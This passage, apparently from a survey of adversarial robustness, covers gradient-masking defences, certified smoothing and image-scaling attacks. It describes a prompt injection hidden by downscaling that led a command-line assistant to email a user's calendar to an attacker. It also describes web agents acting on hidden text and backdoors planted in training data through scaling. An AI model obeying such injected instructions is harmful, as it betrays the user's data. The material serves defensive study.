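Filtering the input takes far less computation than retraining the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of the noise may lie. Random resizing shifts the noise out of alignment with the pixels it was computed for. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 brightness scale, so a pixel of 100 becomes 102. If an attacker lowers the pixel to 98, it still rounds to 102 and the change disappears. But lowering it to 92 makes it round to 85, which enlarges the change from 8 to 17.

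Rounding also disrupts the attacker's calculation. A small change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives projected gradient descent no direction in which to change the pixel.

Athalye and colleagues found a simple remedy. Let $g$ be the filter and $f$ the classifier behind it. A useful filter changes the picture only slightly, so $g(x)\approx x$ and its slope is roughly 1. The attacker runs the real filter forwards but leaves it out of the backward pass:

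$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation is inaccurate at any single step but good enough over many steps. For random filters, the attacker also averages the gradient over many draws, as in the attack on random resizing described earlier. One group had tested filters including cropping, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and reported over 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for the best ones. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero and made the model give the attacker's chosen label every time.

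"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one in part. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training.

Hiding gradients can make an adversarially trained model less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieves alone. The model did worse because it had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

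In the designers' own tests, images altered to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, while a white-box attack, which had full access to the defended model, left it at 80 per cent. Full access can only help an attacker, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Other signs of a failing attack are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, random search that finds errors the gradient attack misses, and accuracy that stays above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit and so could replace it entirely.

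Publishing these signs did not end the problem. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences mentioned in the first section two years later.

### Diffusion purification

Purification filters inputs with a generative model. An early version, PixelDefend, searched near each input image for one to which the model assigned a higher probability. Its designers reported 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9 per cent.

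Later versions use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defender first mixes the incoming picture $x$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

Here $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The added noise must be strong enough to obscure the attacker's perturbation, which the model then replaces with plausible detail, but not so strong that it also obscures the dog.

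An attack on diffusion purification has to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which use random numbers that change on every run. Many early tests used approximate gradients or judged each picture on a single run. Talluri recounts that when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, the apparent robustness collapsed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Diffusion purification can still hinder attackers who do not know about it, but it is less robust than its first results suggested.

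### AutoAttack, and the case for detectors

Much of the early confusion arose because each group chose and tuned its own attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, fixes the choice. It combines four attacks that need no tuning by the tester:

- two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from differences between logits
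- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, the query attack described earlier, which can expose a model that hides its gradients

AutoAttack counts a picture as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all four of its attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this test. They also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, since designers could otherwise tune defences to the fixed set. An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. According to Talluri, a later attack by Guo and colleagues lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models, and Li and colleagues found that even TRADES can hide gradients under some training settings.

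Some researchers have objected that the AutoAttack test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all images altered by AutoAttack at a noise limit of 8/255, and argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) also describes a way to find traces of the noise in the strengths of the frequencies that make up an image.

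AutoAttack tries only to change the label, not to make the input look natural, but an attacker who expects a detector can add the detector's suspicion score to the loss and lower both together. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Athalye and colleagues found that one later detector, which measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, missed high-confidence adversarial images even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

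False alarms also limit detectors. If a website receives a million pictures a day, 100 of them attacked, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary pictures raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and catches at most 100 attacks. Detection is a reasonable way to catch careless attackers, but an excellent result against AutoAttack is weak evidence that a detector will catch careful ones.

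### Progress since 2017, and its cost

In June 2021 the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 66.56 per cent accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. By 2023 the record was 71.07 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to about 74 per cent in 2024, training on 300 million synthetic pictures from a generative model, compared with the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 itself.

The current record builds on their model. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step after training that removes small variations of the network's internal features around their averages, so an attacker cannot exploit them. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, and clean accuracy slipped from 93.68 to 93.63. Flattening the features also removes their gradients, which many attacks rely on, so this gain deserves a little more caution than the original 73.71 per cent.

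Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first on CIFAR-10. Scores are much lower without large networks and synthetic data. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), two established training methods reach about 50 per cent robust accuracy and 81 to 82 per cent clean accuracy on a small standard network.

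Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones to find how much accuracy they lose on clean inputs. The table's accuracy figures are percentages for the most robust model in each group. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, among models whose exact architecture has a published score with ordinary training.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Average clean loss |
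|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 8.5 |

The most any robust model gained over its ordinary counterpart was 0.4 points. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the ordinary scores come from different publications and training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra data, which probably makes the true loss of accuracy larger than the table shows. For a company that faces few attacks, the added robustness may not justify eight more errors in every hundred ordinary pictures.

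Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the resulting loss to a formula:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of pictures. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and pictures, and $B$ and $E$ shrink as the synthetic pictures become more realistic. The fitted curve levels off near 90 per cent robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading Nvidia or AMD processors of 2024.

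Human accuracy levels off at about the same point. In a small study, the researchers showed participants pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about a tenth of them. Labels can stop fitting because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and noise computed against a robust network tends to change features that people use too. Allowing for these pictures, the best model's realistic shortfall is about 15 percentage points, not 25. The estimate of the computing power needed to close that gap is much less certain, since it relies on extrapolating about a billionfold beyond the largest model the researchers trained.

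Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. *Mind the box* (2021) tested models under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the changes but allows large changes to a few pixels. With a budget of 12, the accuracy of a model trained against L-infinity noise fell from 88.7 to 4.9 per cent, while a model trained against L1 noise kept 60.3 per cent. Talluri recounts that when Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

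### Randomised smoothing

A better attack would lower any of these scores. But randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, makes it possible to prove that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of each copy, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. This voting system, called the smoothed classifier, outputs the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, A, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up, B.

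Now suppose an attacker shifts the picture by a perturbation of L2 length $r$. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance but keeps its shape, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The classifier's answers on the overlap have not changed, and this limits how many votes A can lose. The derivation works out the worst case:

1. Among all the ways the classifier could assign label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.
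2. With a flat boundary, only movement along the shift matters, and the problem has one dimension. The boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original picture, where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.
3. Moving the cloud a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers A's share to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ converts back to a probability.
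4. By the same argument, B's share can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma\big)$.
5. A still wins as long as its lowest possible share exceeds B's highest. Setting the two equal and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64. In the worst case at that distance, A and B each get half the votes.

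When only two labels receive votes, this is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. They assumed a flat boundary, but the smoothed classifier doesn't need that assumption because a flat boundary is the worst case.

The certificate covers every perturbation with an L2 length below 0.64, including those from future attacks. Hidden gradients cannot inflate it, since the proof doesn't involve an attack. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can have a certificate for a wrong answer, such as labelling a dog as a cat.

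The certified radius of 0.64 is also small. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, noise that uses the full 8/255 budget has an L2 length of 12.2, about 19 times the radius. Turning a single black pixel white also exceeds it. If the change is spread evenly over every value, the radius covers less than half a brightness level each. A larger $\sigma$ can extend the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the noisier copies, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already 128 brightness levels.

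Voting also takes computing time, because the defender does not know $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of copies. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance of error that the defender chooses in advance. If all of 1,000 copies receive label A, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.9.

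### Defences on commercial vision-language models

Companies do not publish what defences their vision-language models have, but researchers can test defences by filtering pictures before uploading them. Jia and colleagues tested six defences this way on six closed models, using 100 image pairs for each. The table shows how often, in per cent, two of the attacks from the previous section still made the model describe the target picture.

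| Defence | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3 | 64.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits | 77.8 | 60.5 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7 | 56.7 |
| ComDefend | 61.8 | 39.3 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 | 38.2 |
| DISCO | 58.7 | 38.2 |

Total-variation minimisation smooths the picture while keeping strong edges. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to clean up attacked pictures. The median filter, which only replaces each value with the middle one of the nine in its neighbourhood, did nearly as well as DISCO. Every defence stopped a smaller share of the otherwise successful attacks from IAU-FOA, the newer method, than from MPCAttack.

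Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similar pattern with their own attack on GPT-5. The attack succeeded on 94 per cent of pictures without a defence and on 90 to 96 per cent after JPEG compression or resizing. Added Gaussian noise lowered the rate to 68 per cent, a median filter to 64, and averaging neighbouring pixels to 56. They tested only 50 pictures, so one picture changes the rate by two percentage points and the differences between the JPEG settings are not meaningful. Their looser success threshold makes their rates look higher than those of Jia and colleagues.

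Both sets of results suggest that this noise does not depend only on the fine detail that JPEG discards. Blurring removes more of the noise but also damages small print, which matters for models used to read documents and screenshots.

In both studies, the researchers applied the filters to finished pictures whose noise was not designed to survive them, so the figures show the most protection a filter is likely to give. An attacker who expects a median filter can apply it at every step while computing the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG compression.

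The companies' own image processing does not appear to hinder the attack much either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 attacked pictures through the ordinary web pages of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 92 per cent succeeded. The same attack averaged 79 per cent success on these models in the main test, so the uploaded pictures were probably stronger than average.

The more reliable defences are hard to apply to models of this kind. A smoothed classifier counts votes for a fixed list of labels, but these models write descriptions, and two descriptions of the same picture rarely match word for word. Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training, which is already very large for these models. Even for a model that recognises only ten kinds of object in tiny pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations.

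## Image-scaling attacks

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced image-scaling attacks with a picture that looks like a sheep at full size but like a wolf once software shrinks it. The classifier receives only the shrunken picture, so "wolf" is the correct label for its input. The change happens during resizing, before the picture reaches the network, so training the network to resist adversarial noise does not help.

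### Resizing as a linear map

Because each pixel of a shrunken image is a weighted sum of source pixels, resizing can be written as matrix multiplication. Common libraries resize the width first and then the height, which takes two matrices:

$$D = L\,A\,R$$

Here $A$ is the full-size image and $D$ the small one. $R$ combines columns to reduce the width, and $L$ combines rows to reduce the height. Software repeats the calculation for the red, green and blue channels. The numbers in $L$ and $R$ depend on the resampling kernel and the two image sizes, but not on the image's pixel values.

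For example, either of these matrices reduces a column of six pixels to two:

$$L_{\text{nearest}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad L_{\text{average}}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the pixels are 200, 50, 200, 200, 90 and 200, the first matrix gives 50 and 90, and the second gives 150 and 163. The first result is much darker because it depends entirely on the two dark pixels.

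The attacker has a source picture $S$ (the sheep) and a small target picture $T$ (the wolf), and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the shrunken image match the target:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|L(S+\Delta)R-T\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 per cent of the brightness range, so each pixel of the shrunken image had to come within about 2.5 levels of the target. This problem is much easier than computing adversarial noise because it involves no neural network. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the best answer or show that none exists.

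Solving for the whole image at once is slow. An image 1,120 pixels square has 1,254,400 unknowns for each colour. Xiao and colleagues therefore split the problem and worked backwards through the resizing:

1. Shrink only the width of the source, which leaves 224 columns of 1,120 pixels each.
2. Change each column as little as possible so that shrinking its height produces the matching column of the target.
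3. Change each row of the full-size source as little as possible so that shrinking its width produces the matching row of the picture from step 2.

This replaces one huge problem with 1,344 small ones for each colour, at a slight cost in precision.

### Why a few pixels control the result

Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,120 to 224 pixels a side copies one pixel from each 5-by-5 block, so it uses only 50,176 of the 1,254,400 source pixels. The attacker can overwrite those pixels with the target image and leave the rest unchanged.

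Suppose every pixel in a block is light grey, with a brightness of 200, and the target has a dark pixel of 50 there. The attacker only has to change the one pixel that the software reads. This lowers the block's average brightness only from 200 to 194, and at a normal viewing distance a person sees something close to the average.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the attack to aliasing, a familiar problem in signal processing, in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, regular samples capture a repeating pattern reliably only if there are at least two samples per repetition. Reading every fifth pixel therefore captures patterns that repeat every ten pixels or more. Finer patterns appear in the samples as coarser patterns that were never in the original. If every fifth column of a white image is black, a person sees thin black lines on white, but software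 that reads only those columns produces a solid black image. An image-scaling attack creates aliasing on purpose by placing the hidden picture in the pixels that the software samples.

Wider kernels reduce aliasing by blending more of the source into each output pixel. If the kernel is $\sigma$ source pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ in each direction, the share of source pixels that the software uses is at most

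$$r\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

The table applies this formula to the reduction from 1,120 to 224 pixels, where $\beta$ is 5. Quiring and colleagues found these window widths in versions of three image libraries from around 2019. When the result exceeds 100 per cent, neighbouring windows overlap and the software uses each source pixel more than once.

| Kernel | Width in source pixels | Upper limit on source pixels used |
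|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (all three libraries) | 1 | 4% |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 2 | 16% |
| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 4 | 64% |
| Area averaging | 5 | 100% |
| Bilinear (Pillow) | 10 | 100%, about 4 times each |
| Bicubic (Pillow) | 20 | 100%, about 16 times each |

Kernels with the same name can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic kernels at a fixed width regardless of how much the image shrank, while Pillow widened them in proportion to the reduction.

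The weights matter as well as the number of pixels. Suppose an output pixel is 0.8 times one source pixel plus 0.2 times another, and the attacker needs to lower it by 150. The smallest change that works lowers the first pixel by 176 and the second by 44, since changes to a heavily weighted pixel have more effect. In general, if the weights are $w$ and the output must change by $t$, the smallest change has an L2 length of

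$$\frac{|t|}{\|w\|_2}$$

For nearest-neighbour resizing, this gives 150. For an equal average of 25 pixels, it gives 750, and every pixel in the block has to fall by 150, so the target is already visible in the full-size image.

The table gives upper limits, and an attacker who chooses the image size can get below them. At a ratio of 5, OpenCV centres the kernel for output pixel $p$ at position $5(p+0.5)-0.5 = 5p+2$, which is always a whole number, so the centre falls exactly on a source pixel. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels are zero at every nonzero whole-number distance from their centre, so all three reduce to nearest-neighbour and read 1 pixel in 25. Quiring and colleagues found that this happens in OpenCV at every odd whole-number ratio above 1, and in TensorFlow at every whole-number ratio. The sheep picture by Xiao and colleagues shrank from 672 pixels wide to 224, a ratio of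 3, so OpenCV's bilinear kernel read only one column in three.

In a successful attack, the shrunken image must match the target and the full-size image must still look like the source. Quiring and colleagues tested both conditions with 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures and VGG19, a standard classifier. The first was easy to meet with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic kernels. Even with Pillow's bilinear kernel, for which the solver sometimes found no solution, VGG19 put 87 per cent of the images in the target category. To test the second, they asked 36 people which of three categories they could see in attack images. When the image shrank more than fivefold, most participants saw only the source in images made for OpenCV or TensorFlow. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, they always noticed the target.

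### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs to know the resizing kernel and the size of the shrunken image, but not the model's weights, categories or training data. This is the main practical difference from adversarial noise, since making that noise requires either access to the model or a surrogate that resembles it. One attack image works on every model that uses the same resizing step, but it may stop working if the operator changes the input size by a few pixels, even if the model stays the same.

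An outsider can often work out these settings because there are few to choose from. Xiao and colleagues tried this in 2019 on four cloud services that kept their settings secret. Each test image hid four animal pictures, and each hidden picture appeared only under one combination of size and kernel, so the animal that the service named revealed its settings. They needed 150 test images and a few minutes to cover 100 sizes, two libraries and three kernels.

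The researchers then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs that contained no sheep or similar animals. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60 per cent of them as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began working on a fix, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2019.

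Vision-language models are harder to probe because some resize images to dimensions that depend on the size of the upload. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a way to infer the preparation steps from text answers alone, without gradients or probabilities. The method assumes that the system does not crop the image, which an outsider can check by placing marks near the edges and asking the model whether it sees them. Probing is unnecessary for products with published resizing rules.

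An attack can fail even when the attacker knows the scaling settings. If the system crops, blurs or rotates an image before shrinking it, the altered pixels may no longer line up with the ones the software reads. An attacker who knows about these steps can often allow for them. Strong contrast between the two pictures can also make the changes easier to see. Xiao and colleagues note that hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots.

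The reduction must also be large. On the standard tier for Claude models, the 1920 by 1080 dog photograph from the first section shrinks by a factor of only 1.3. Even a nearest-neighbour kernel would use 57 per cent of its pixels, so an attacker could hide little in the image. An attacker can increase the ratio by uploading a larger image, up to the service's limit.

### Hiding poisoned training images

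The same method can hide changes to training data. People who check a training set usually look at the full-size pictures, while the model learns from the shrunken ones. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of poisoning.

The first planted a backdoor. The researchers put a black square in the lower-left corner of some training pictures and gave them the attacker's chosen label, so the model learned to link the square with that label. When they altered 5 per cent of the training data, the square produced the chosen label almost every time. Hiding the square with an image-scaling attack, either in the training pictures or in the pictures used later to activate the backdoor, did not lower the success rate.

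An attacker could use image scaling to plant a backdoor in a model that reads road signs. The training pictures would show a sticker only after they were scaled down. After training, a physical sticker on a sign would activate the backdoor, without a scaling attack on the camera image.

The second kind of poisoning left the labels correct. To make the model label one particular dog picture $Z$ as a cat, the researchers blended a faint copy of it into pictures of cats:

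$$X' = 0.3\,Z + 0.7\,X$$

Each blended picture $X'$ kept the label "cat", so the model learned to link the features of that dog with cats. The dog was noticeable at full strength. After the researchers hid it, it appeared only in the shrunken version, and the attack succeeded almost as often as before.

The blended dog picture was easier to hide than the black square. The square changes a sampled pixel of brightness 200 by the full 200 levels, which leaves a patch of unusual noise in one corner. If the dog picture has a brightness of 50 at that point, blending changes the pixel by only 45 levels. The researchers could not see the noise from blending even on close inspection, but they did not run a user study.

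The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers enlarged 32-pixel pictures to 256 pixels, so the software shrank them eightfold in each dimension. At that ratio, TensorFlow's bilinear kernel uses only 1 pixel in 64. The attacker also has to know what size the trainer will use. Many training programs crop each picture at random before resizing it, which would usually move the hidden pixels out of alignment. The attack is therefore most plausible for an insider or a contractor who knows the whole training process.

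### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

A vision-language model can read text in an image, so an attacker can hide a written instruction instead of another picture. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material that a user only asked it to process.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated such attacks on several deployed products, including Google Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the Genspark assistant. Some of these models accept images of many sizes, but the software around them still shrank large uploads. The researchers identified each system's kernel from how it distorted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

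The researchers hid the text in areas of a picture that looked almost uniformly dark at full size. They brightened the background pixels that the scaling algorithm weights heavily, so that shrinking the picture turned the background red and left the letters black.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the hidden text led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack also depended on the tool's setup, which let the model use a connected service without asking the user to confirm each action. The tool did not show users the shrunken image, and another product, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the full-size version. Trail of Bits gave no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked on these products.

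*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025) describes a program that adds noise to a large image, sends the image to the model, scores the reply and adjusts the noise until the attack succeeds. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 32.1 per cent for attacks that do not adapt to the model's replies. The results section instead reports 87 per cent for one search method and 91 per cent for another. It has no results for non-adaptive attacks, so no published data support the abstract's comparison.

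Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. The first search method needed an average of 23.4 rounds to succeed, and each round involves at least one query, yet the paper reports only 12.5 queries per attempt. The noise was also large, averaging about 22 brightness levels for the first method and 18 for the second. Zeeshan and Satti call it imperceptible, but both averages exceed the 16-level limit at which adversarial noise can already show as grain. They did not test whether the same noise worked on images that were never shrunk, so resizing may not explain their results. With only 20 images and one model, the study is weak evidence about image-scaling attacks.

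*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more careful study of a method called SISS. The method uses an image generator to draw a busy scene, such as woven fabric or a snowy forest, whose light and dark areas also form large letters. It does not calculate which pixels the software will read. At 512 by 512 pixels, the fine texture distracts from the letters. Shrinking the image to 64 by 64 removes the texture and leaves the letters.

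This mechanism differs from aliasing because the letters are a coarse pattern already present in the full-size image, so a kernel that blends every pixel preserves them. In a separate test, area averaging left the success rate almost unchanged, at 67 per cent compared with 68.

The researchers improved the generator by letting it learn from its successes:

1. Generate 5,000 images, each with a short hidden instruction.
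2. Show each one to a surrogate, the open model Qwen2.5-VL, at both sizes.
3. Keep the images whose text the surrogate missed at 512 pixels but read at 64.
4. Train the generator further on those images and repeat.

The share of images that passed this test rose from 30 per cent to 65 per cent two rounds later. The researchers then tried a fixed set of 300 test images on four closed models. They counted a success only if a model missed the text at full size and read it in the shrunken copy. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

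| Model | Shrunk to 64 pixels | Shrunk to 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3 | 7.0 |
| Average | 58.75 | 17.68 |

The average fell to 6.85 per cent at 224 pixels and 5.60 per cent at 336. These larger sizes are closer to what real systems use. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 resizes images to 336 by 336, and InternVL3.5 takes inputs of 448 by 448. The low-detail setting for GPT-6 Astra allows up to 512 pixels a side. None of these systems shrinks an ordinary upload to 64 pixels. The researchers shrank the images themselves before sending them, then asked each model what text it could see. The 58.75 per cent therefore applies to extreme shrinking, and the figures at 224 and 336 pixels are a better guide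 to the risk for current models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested web agents, models that operate a browser. Each agent visited a page with one of the images, some ordinary controls and ten attacker-controlled elements. Agents based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7 per cent of runs, and those based on GPT-4o in 30.3 per cent. The agents acted on the text far less often, with the Gemini agents doing something the attacker wanted in 4.00 per cent of runs, compared with 2.33 per cent for baseline images, and the GPT-4o agents in 3.67 per cent, compared with 1.67 per cent.

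With 300 test images, these percentages correspond to 12 runs versus 7 and 11 versus 5, differences small enough to be due to chance. The instructions also told the agents to look for hidden text, which an agent with an ordinary task would probably notice less often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack can influence an agent but does not reliably take control of it.

### Different images that become identical

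Shrinking an image from 1,120 to 224 pixels a side reduces 1,254,400 numbers per colour to 50,176, so a vast number of large images shrink to the same small one. In the original attack, the attacker picks one that looks like a sheep. Two large images can also look different to a person but become exactly the same image after resizing.

The simplest case is a kernel that averages pairs of pixels. It turns 100 and 100 into 100, and it also turns 120 and 80 into 100. Adding 20 to one pixel and subtracting 20 from the other makes no difference to the result. In the notation used earlier, the attacker needs a change $v$ that the resizing matrix maps to zero:

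$$L\,v=0$$

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, a paper from September 2026, built a program called AliasForge to find such changes for the resizing steps of real vision-language models. When a bicubic kernel halves an image, the smallest pattern that disappears is (1, −3, 3, −1). In the common version of this kernel, each output pixel draws on eight neighbouring pixels in a row, with weights of −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, each divided by 256. If the pattern falls on the middle four, it contributes

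$$29\cdot1-111\cdot3+111\cdot3-29\cdot1=0$$

The neighbouring output pixel reads a window two places along, where the sum is again zero:

$$111\cdot1-29\cdot3-9\cdot3+3\cdot1=0$$

The pattern also cancels in all the other windows. Multiplying it by 20 changes the four pixels by 20, −60, 60 and −20, which is enough to see, but its effect on the scaled image is still exactly zero. Repeating the pattern over several rows draws a visible mark. In one of the paper's examples, a picture with three marks and a picture with two become bit-for-bit identical when software scales them to half size.

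The cancellation has to be exact. Image libraries store their weights as whole numbers, so AliasForge also searches for whole-number patterns. When the researchers instead calculated fractional patterns and rounded them, all 72 attempts failed, and about 1 per cent of the output values differed.

A model asked how many marks the picture contains cannot answer correctly for both images, because it receives the same numbers each time. Its average accuracy over the pair is exactly 50 per cent, however long it reasons. Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed that the images became identical for all 45 pairs they built for three open models. None of 147 control attempts produced identical images. On the 18 pairs for which they measured the models' scores, the two images in each pair received the same score.

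The researchers built AliasForge to test whether systems can tell that an image lacks the information they need, not as an attack. But an attacker could use the same construction to show a human reviewer a mark that the model cannot detect. Area averaging, which resists the original attack, does not prevent this. Cakiroglu and colleagues found exact collisions for an equivalent kernel at every ratio where they reconstructed it.

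However, the attack works only for certain image sizes. The researchers examined 20 resizing configurations with bicubic kernels and found usable patterns in 17, all of which shrank the image by a whole-number factor. They ruled out their construction for the other three, which had fractional ratios. Patterns that cancel out exist for every ratio above 1, but they may require changes far larger than the 255 levels a pixel allows. For a Lanczos kernel that halves the image, the pattern needs a change of at least 63,150 levels.

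Few natural photographs are a suitable size, although an attacker can choose the size. The picture's brightness values must also be far enough from the limits of 0 and 255 to leave room for the pattern. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suit the method, they obtained 48 identical pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

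## Defences against image-scaling attacks

An image-scaling attack works when software reads only a few of the source pixels. A defender can switch to a kernel that uses all of them, or use neighbouring pixels to rebuild the few that the software reads. Both have stopped attackers who knew about them from hiding one picture inside another. Hidden adversarial noise can still get past some versions of these defences, and large lettering in a busy scene gets past nearly all of them.

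### Kernels that use every pixel

Quiring and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a scaling kernel is safe only if it is at least as wide as the reduction ratio, so that it reads every source pixel, and weights all pixels in its window equally. Area averaging meets both conditions. Anti-aliased resizing, as in Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, widens the window but still gives more weight to the pixels near its centre. Reading every pixel takes longer, and equal weights blur detail that a classifier may need.

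Area averaging leaves only a faint trace of the hidden picture. In the previous section's light-grey block, where the attacker lowers one pixel in 25 from 200 to 50, area averaging outputs 194 instead of 50. In tests, such traces were too weak to produce the attacker's label, though they sometimes stopped the classifier from recognising the original picture.

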